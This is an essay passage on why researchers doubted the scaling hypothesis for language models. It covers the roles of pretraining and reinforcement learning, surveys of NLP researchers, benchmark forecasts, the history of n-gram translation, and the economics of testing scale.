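The scaling hypothesis of 2020 was mostly about pretraining, but most of the models in these tests had more than pretraining behind them. Developers had also fine-tuned them on people's judgements of their answers, rewarded them for solving problems that a computer could check, connected them to tools, and let them use much more compute on each answer. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. A success of that kind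 cannot show what a larger model could do with pretraining alone.

The contributions of pretraining and human feedback to GPT-4 are fairly easy to separate. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the smooth fall in loss had continued. OpenAI's technical report gives GPT-4's score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after, so nearly all of its ability on such questions came from pretraining.

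Results on Chollet's ARC puzzles support the skeptics. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o in four years. OpenAI's o3, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, then scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much compute. OpenAI had included some of the public ARC puzzles in o3's training, so part of the jump may be due to practice. Years of scaling up pretraining had barely raised scores before o3, as Chollet had predicted in 2019 for systems that get their skill from large amounts of training data.

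It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out ones that pretraining already supplied. Patel's Skeptic held the second view. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained with reinforcement learning beat the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved more problems when each had hundreds of attempts. The extra training had apparently made the models more likely to produce solutions that the pretrained models could already reach. Researchers at Nvidia reported the same year that longer reinforcement learning could produce solutions the original model never found, so the result may depend on how long the training lasts.

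If the Tsinghua result holds widely, it strengthens the case for pretraining, because most of the ability would already have been present after pretraining. But an ability that appears once in several hundred attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognise the right answer. For a long enough proof, a model might need more attempts than anyone could run.

The two kinds of training also depend on each other. As Patel's Believer explains, reinforcement learning needs something to reward. A model can learn from solving a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, but it gets no signal if it never solves it. The same method would probably have achieved very little with GPT-2. The GPT-3 team had already suggested using human judgements and reinforcement learning, so these additions were not new ideas in 2022. The evidence therefore goes against the view that larger pretraining led nowhere,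 but it gives much less support to the claim that pretraining alone would have been enough.

### The doubt since 2022

Doubts about scale remained common among researchers. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Someone can hold this old doubt and still expect the models to be extremely useful. The survey came before the mathematical results of 2026.

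In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had. Altman, Musk and LeCun mocked him for it. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus argued that scaling alone had failed, and quoted Nadella, who had since made a similar point about scaling laws. He also pointed to Grok 3, from Musk's company, which used 15 times the compute of its predecessor but still hallucinated an earthquake in Montana in a response to him.

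His strongest point in 2025 was about models that reason before answering. Companies were demonstrating them on mathematics and code, where they can generate huge amounts of checked training data, but he expected the method to work poorly on the open-ended problems of ordinary life. This prediction was new and testable, and the proofs of 2026 don't count against it, since a computer can check a proof.

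The Remote Labor Index is a better test, because it gives AI systems real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The gains have spread well beyond mathematics and code, but the model still fell short on most of the projects. Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies, although the examples he used to support it no longer do.

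LeCun's position has hardly changed since his comparison with airplanes. In 2025 he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Late that year he announced that he was leaving Meta (formerly Facebook) to start a company that builds models of the physical world, an alternative he was not testing when he criticised GPT-3.

Sutton's objection is newer, and it uses the bitter lesson to argue against language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn from what people have written, not from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as search and learning overtook hand-written chess knowledge. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is partly what he wants, but it usually stops when the model is released, and Sutton wants systems that never stop learning.

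Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he had done so much to make OpenAI spend on compute. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. He no longer believed that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, since pretraining data is finite and models generalise much worse than people do. His view had changed less than this suggests, because in 2017, when he was asking for thousands of GPUs, he already thought that several key ideas were missing.

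## Why the returns to scale were discounted

In the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, a group of language researchers surveyed their field about scale. Although the survey came slightly after the arguments of 2017 to 2021, it is still the best guide to how common the doubts were. It also recorded how common respondents thought those doubts were.

### What researchers believed about scale and about one another

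In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked people who work in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with each of 32 contested statements, and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. The statement on scale was the strong claim that existing techniques, scaled up with whatever compute and data this century might provide, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field.

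| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on sciences such as linguistics and psychology | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

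Respondents misjudged their field's views on scaling more than on any other question in the survey. Most were skeptics, but they thought the field was almost evenly divided. They guessed the split almost exactly on whether language models could understand language, a question people had argued about in public for two years.

Liam Dugan, a Pennsylvania doctoral student, read the survey at his first conference and thought, "They sound like nutcases." He told Quanta Magazine that he brushed off the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence.

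The survey's sample was small and lopsided. The results cover only 327 of the 480 people who finished the survey, those who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in three years. They were about 5% of the researchers eligible. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the field's professional association, and only 3% were in China. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. If skeptics were more likely to respond, respondents' guesses about the field's views could have been closer to the truth than their own answers. But for the guess of 47% to be right, researchers who didn't respond would have to have been nearly three times as likely to favour scaling as those who did.

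The wording matters more, because anyone who could think of one important problem that scaling would leave unsolved had to disagree, even if they otherwise expected a lot from it. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps toward general intelligence. So the 17% figure measures support for an extreme version of the scaling hypothesis. The 72% who thought the field paid too much attention to scale are better evidence of the general mood, although that answer may reflect a preference about research as much as a forecast.

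### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned predictions from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems that are not multiple-choice, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that range from high-school to professional level.

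| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool a network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Even so, Steinhardt had found their forecasts surprisingly bold when he first saw them, because the best score at the time was 6.9%. Someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what any model could do.

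Scale was only one of several simultaneous improvements that the forecasters had underestimated. The MATH record belonged to Minerva, a Google model trained on an extra 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It wrote out its working, solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, they had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, and they were partly right. The MMLU record belonged to Chinchilla, a smaller model than GPT-3.

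Some forecasters did better the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several sets of predictions with the scores of June 2023. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low. In a separate tournament, generalists with excellent records on other subjects at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024, but the top score reached 69.6% a year early. They had apparently not heard about Minerva. AI experts in the same tournament did better, as did Steinhardt, who had listed the likely sources of improvement and estimated each one. He correctly expected larger general-purpose models to account for most of the gain on MMLU.

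Steinhardt had previously thought, based on hallway conversations, that experts were even more pessimistic than forecasters. He suspects that experts predict better when they have to write down a number and could win a little money. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, and experts who volunteer for a tournament are probably better informed than most, but it suggests that some of the discounting was a casual impression that a few hours of calculation would have changed.

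### Poor returns and unnamed benefits

Some skeptics had calculated the returns to scale and found them poor. With the exponents that Baidu and OpenAI measured, halving a language model's loss takes between thousands and a million times the resources, and most people would turn down an investment on those terms. Thompson's group and Facebook's Jerome Pesenti reasoned this way in public. But this explains only the doubts of people who had looked at scaling curves or training bills. The linguists who called the transformer a hack in 2017 were judging whether its design had anything to do with language.

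Nobody could say what abilities the money spent on scaling would buy. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, was sympathetic to scaling laws and wanted more of them, but noted that their successes so far had mostly been in predicting loss, which is hard to interpret as ability. Tal Linzen told Quanta Magazine that five or ten years earlier he would never have thought you could get a language model to do something just by typing an instruction. In 2019, nobody would have told a manager that a 25% fall in loss could make this possible.

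This ignorance should have made people uncertain in both directions, so it doesn't explain why so many settled on a low estimate. They needed some reason to expect disappointment, and people who had worked on machine translation had a good one.

### The large language models of 2005

In 2005 Franz Och, who had helped invent the leading methods of machine translation before he joined Google, gave a workshop talk. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes it from the memory of a coauthor who attended. Och showed a bar chart of translation quality against the number of words in the training text. Quality kept rising up to the last bar, which represented a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processors. Established academics worried about their grant applications, and doctoral students wondered whether to leave the field.

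Google's system relied on an n-gram model, which estimates the next word from counts of short word sequences. It has no neural network and is closer to a lookup table. The 2007 version used 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3. Each doubling of the text added about the same number of points to the translation score, a pattern as regular as the gains OpenAI later measured.

For several years large commercial systems won the annual competitions for translation into English. Then further gains became too expensive even for rich companies, which looked for quicker improvements elsewhere. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, helped by a program that stored n-gram models efficiently. Neural networks overtook n-gram systems within a few years, and Google switched to neural translation in 2016.

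Saphra and colleagues think this history supports Sutton's bitter lesson, because the researchers who spent those years adding grammar and meaning to translation systems produced no lasting inventions. It also supports the doubters, because the scaled-up method stayed on its curve, giving the same small gain each time spending doubled, until a different method replaced it. Anyone who had lived through this could reasonably expect the same of GPT-3, even if they fully accepted Kaplan and colleagues' curves.

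The analogy has a weakness that was already visible in 2020. Bigger n-gram models improved translation, but nobody found that they had also learned to add. In interviews a few years later, a minority of NLP researchers drew this distinction. One said the new models showed "emergence in addition to scale", whereas earlier efforts had brought only diminishing returns.

### Cost, novelty and status

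Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) conducted those interviews with 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023 for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*. Interviewees described a cycle in which researchers publish a wave of papers applying a successful new method to every available task, then start looking for its flaws and for new ideas once the easy results are gone. The interviewers called these two phases "exploit" and "explore". Most interviewees thought little of exploit work, even when they had done it themselves, and one joked that his exploit papers were his most cited.

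Many of them put scaling in that category. One said it was "super simple" once you had the GPUs. Another called it "a reliable recipe" for more useful behaviour but also "actually a bad way to achieve our goals". This researcher did not doubt that scaling worked, but thought it was a poor sort of achievement and wanted someone to find a cheaper way to get the same results. The few who regarded scaling as difficult engineering with surprising results respected it more.

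A taste for novelty can't fully explain why researchers discounted scaling, because the same people complained that the field cared about little except benchmark scores. A typical paper had to beat the record by another 2% to have its result bolded in the table. Scaling was the most dependable way to do that, so researchers who could afford it had a strong incentive to try it.

Most of the skeptics couldn't afford to train models at that scale. Interviewees talked about "an upper class of AI" and about having to build on models they could not reproduce. In the Metasurvey, respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think private firms had too much influence. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between any two statements from different sections of the survey. It doesn't show which opinion came first. Perhaps people resented research they were shut out of,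 or perhaps they thought scaling was a mistake and blamed the companies for it. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that the industry researchers behind the early scaling work had never been close to academic NLP researchers, who saw them as outsiders, and that the two groups didn't talk to each other much.

Resentment would not explain the doubts of people with large budgets, such as Pesenti. The timing of the interviews is also a problem, because they began in the month ChatGPT came out, when language researchers were reconsidering what scale could do. Most of the interviewees worked at well-known Western institutions and had stayed in the field. One of the interviewers, Emma Strubell, had led the 2019 study of how much energy training uses. However, Gururaja and colleagues noticed the same pattern as the Metasurvey. Many interviewees talked about how highly other people valued scaling, but few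 valued it highly themselves.

### Whether criticism was the safe choice

Bowman thought his colleagues had become so anxious to avoid hype that they were falsely understating what AI systems could do, which he called underclaiming. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that reading-comprehension systems did much worse when a program added a misleading sentence to the passage. The best system they tested fell from 81 points to 39. On the same test, a model from 2019 fell from 89 to 69. Yet papers in 2020, including the one in which Linzen objected to the amount of text that models were using, still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

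Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference to see how common the problem was. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A reader of the literature would therefore compare the latest successes with the failures of much older models, and might conclude that the successes were fake. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than guessing, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%.

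Bowman wrote that reviewers were used to catching exaggerated claims of success, and he wanted them to be as strict about exaggerated claims of failure. This is decent evidence that negative claims faced less scrutiny, but weaker evidence that people adopted them for advantage. Bowman suggested more innocent reasons. Careful analysis takes a long time, and researchers often stick with an old model to reproduce a known effect before adding to it. High benchmark scores had also led to disappointment so often that it was "rational to treat new encouraging results with extreme skepticism".

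There are two further reasons to think that the doubt was mostly sincere. Respondents to the Metasurvey believed that about half their colleagues favoured scaling, so disagreeing with it can't have felt like the way to fit in. And the Hypermind forecasters, who had no standing in NLP to protect and were paid for being right, made the same mistake about MATH and MMLU. (They were not paid much. The prize money came to about $20 per question for each participant.)

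Any protection critics had did not last. In late 2023 Yejin Choi published a paper showing that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits. People who had run no experiments of their own questioned whether she had run hers correctly. "It was almost as if I'd hurt their baby," she told Quanta Magazine.

### Whether people misjudged exponential growth

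A popular psychological explanation is that people cannot grasp exponential growth. In the classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a fast-growing series by intuition. According to a follow-up study, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people behaved as if they had noticed only a small part of the growth rate.

People can greatly underestimate exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told Swiss university students that 974 people had an infection and that the number was growing by 26% a day. The students' median guess for the number of cases after 30 days was 15,000, but the correct answer was about a million. Other students were told that the number doubled every three days, which is the same rate, and their median guess was 256,000. More than four-fifths of each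 group expected most of the others to guess too low, so knowing about the bias did not prevent it.

The tendency to underestimate exponential growth can explain only part of the skepticism about scaling. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing exponentially, and someone who underestimated that growth would have underestimated how soon a model like GPT-3 could exist. But each increase in scale brought a smaller improvement, so a person who saw diminishing returns in a scaling curve had read it correctly. Ryan Carey took the exponential growth in compute seriously, and for that reason he concluded that it would have to stop within a few years.

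OpenAI also made the trends about as easy to grasp as it could. It described the growth in compute by its doubling time, the framing that Schonger and Sele's students found easier. It plotted loss on logarithmic axes, which Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) found help a good deal in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. Their 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an epidemic on a graph and estimated the number of cases on day 30. On ordinary axes they guessed far too low, especially when the vertical axis had plenty of empty room at the top. On logarithmic axes they were close to right when growth averaged 31% a day, but still too low when it was faster. None of these studies tested machine-learning researchers, who read such charts every week.

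### The case that the doubters were right to doubt

All these explanations are based on the premise that the discount was an error. The low estimate may instead have been sensible, since an outcome reasonably judged unlikely can still happen.

An outsider who gave scaling one chance in five was hardly foolish, since even people who had built the models or followed them most closely were unsure. Amodei, Branwen and Kaplan's group believed in scaling, but all had expected, or thought it quite possible, that the trends would soon end. Chris Callison-Burch told Quanta Magazine about ChatGPT, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did."

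Hindsight also hides the bets on size that did not come off:

- From 1984 Douglas Lenat's Cyc project tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand. After nearly four decades it had tens of millions of them, and it still had not reached the point at which Lenat hoped it would learn the rest by reading.
- In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European project he founded received about €600 million and ended in 2023 without one.
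- OpenAI, where Sutskever had expected to see robotics solved within three years, closed its robotics team by 2021 because it could not get enough data.
- Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model with 530 billion parameters, and within months Chinchilla beat it with 70 billion.

These cases are not equally good comparisons with language models. Lenat's Cyc scaled up human labour, and Markram had no measured curve linking the size of a simulation to anything a brain does. Language models had a measured scaling curve that covered many orders of magnitude by 2020, so a fair skeptic should have given them better odds than Cyc. But Google's n-gram models also had a reliable curve and were still superseded. The robotics failure happened inside the laboratory that believed in scale most, which is evidence against blaming the other failures on a lack of conviction.

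The record does show that these predictions were too confident. The Hypermind forecasters had reason to expect 12.7% on MATH, but they should not have treated 50% as practically impossible on a benchmark that only a few kinds of model had ever attempted. Bisk and colleagues reasonably doubted that scaling would continue to help on LAMBADA, but they had too little evidence to rule it out. Both groups could have allowed for a wider range of outcomes without any drawback.

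### Disbelief and the decision not to test

Doubting that something will work is different from deciding not to find out. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company could run a trial for $5 million that would bring in $200 million if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. With p as the chance of success, the trial is worth running if

$$p \times \$200\ \text{million} > \$5\ \text{million}, \qquad p > 2.5\%$$

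An executive who was 90% sure the trial would fail should still pay for it, because it would return $20 million on average. At those odds, a skeptic and a believer should both fund it, even if they disagree about whether it would succeed.

The cost in this example is close to the usual estimate for GPT-3's compute, but the payoff was highly uncertain, and modest changes to the assumptions change the threshold a lot. Adding $10 million for salaries raises it from 2.5% to 7.5%. If competitors then copied the model and left the company with a quarter of the payoff, the project would need a 30% chance of success, and many reasonable people in 2020 would have put the odds below that. A company also receives many proposals with a small chance of a large reward. Funding forty trials like this one, each with a 2.5% chance of success, would cost $200 million and return $200 million on average.

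A cautious company could have started smaller. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes about a thirteenth of GPT-3's compute, or roughly $400,000 at the same prices. That would have shown whether the loss still followed the scaling trend, but it would have been a worse guide to abilities such as arithmetic, which mostly appeared only at GPT-3's full size.

The charge of failing to test the scaling hypothesis applies to fewer companies than it seems to, since Google, DeepMind and Microsoft soon trained or paid for very large models. A university group could not have spent $5 million on a test, however likely its members thought it was to succeed.

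Academics could have run a much cheaper test. Bowman pointed out that a method for analysing BERT would generally run unmodified on RoBERTa or DeBERTa, since the newer models had nearly identical designs and software. Repeating an experiment on one of them could have shown whether a weakness was shrinking. None of the ten papers in his sample used DeBERTa.
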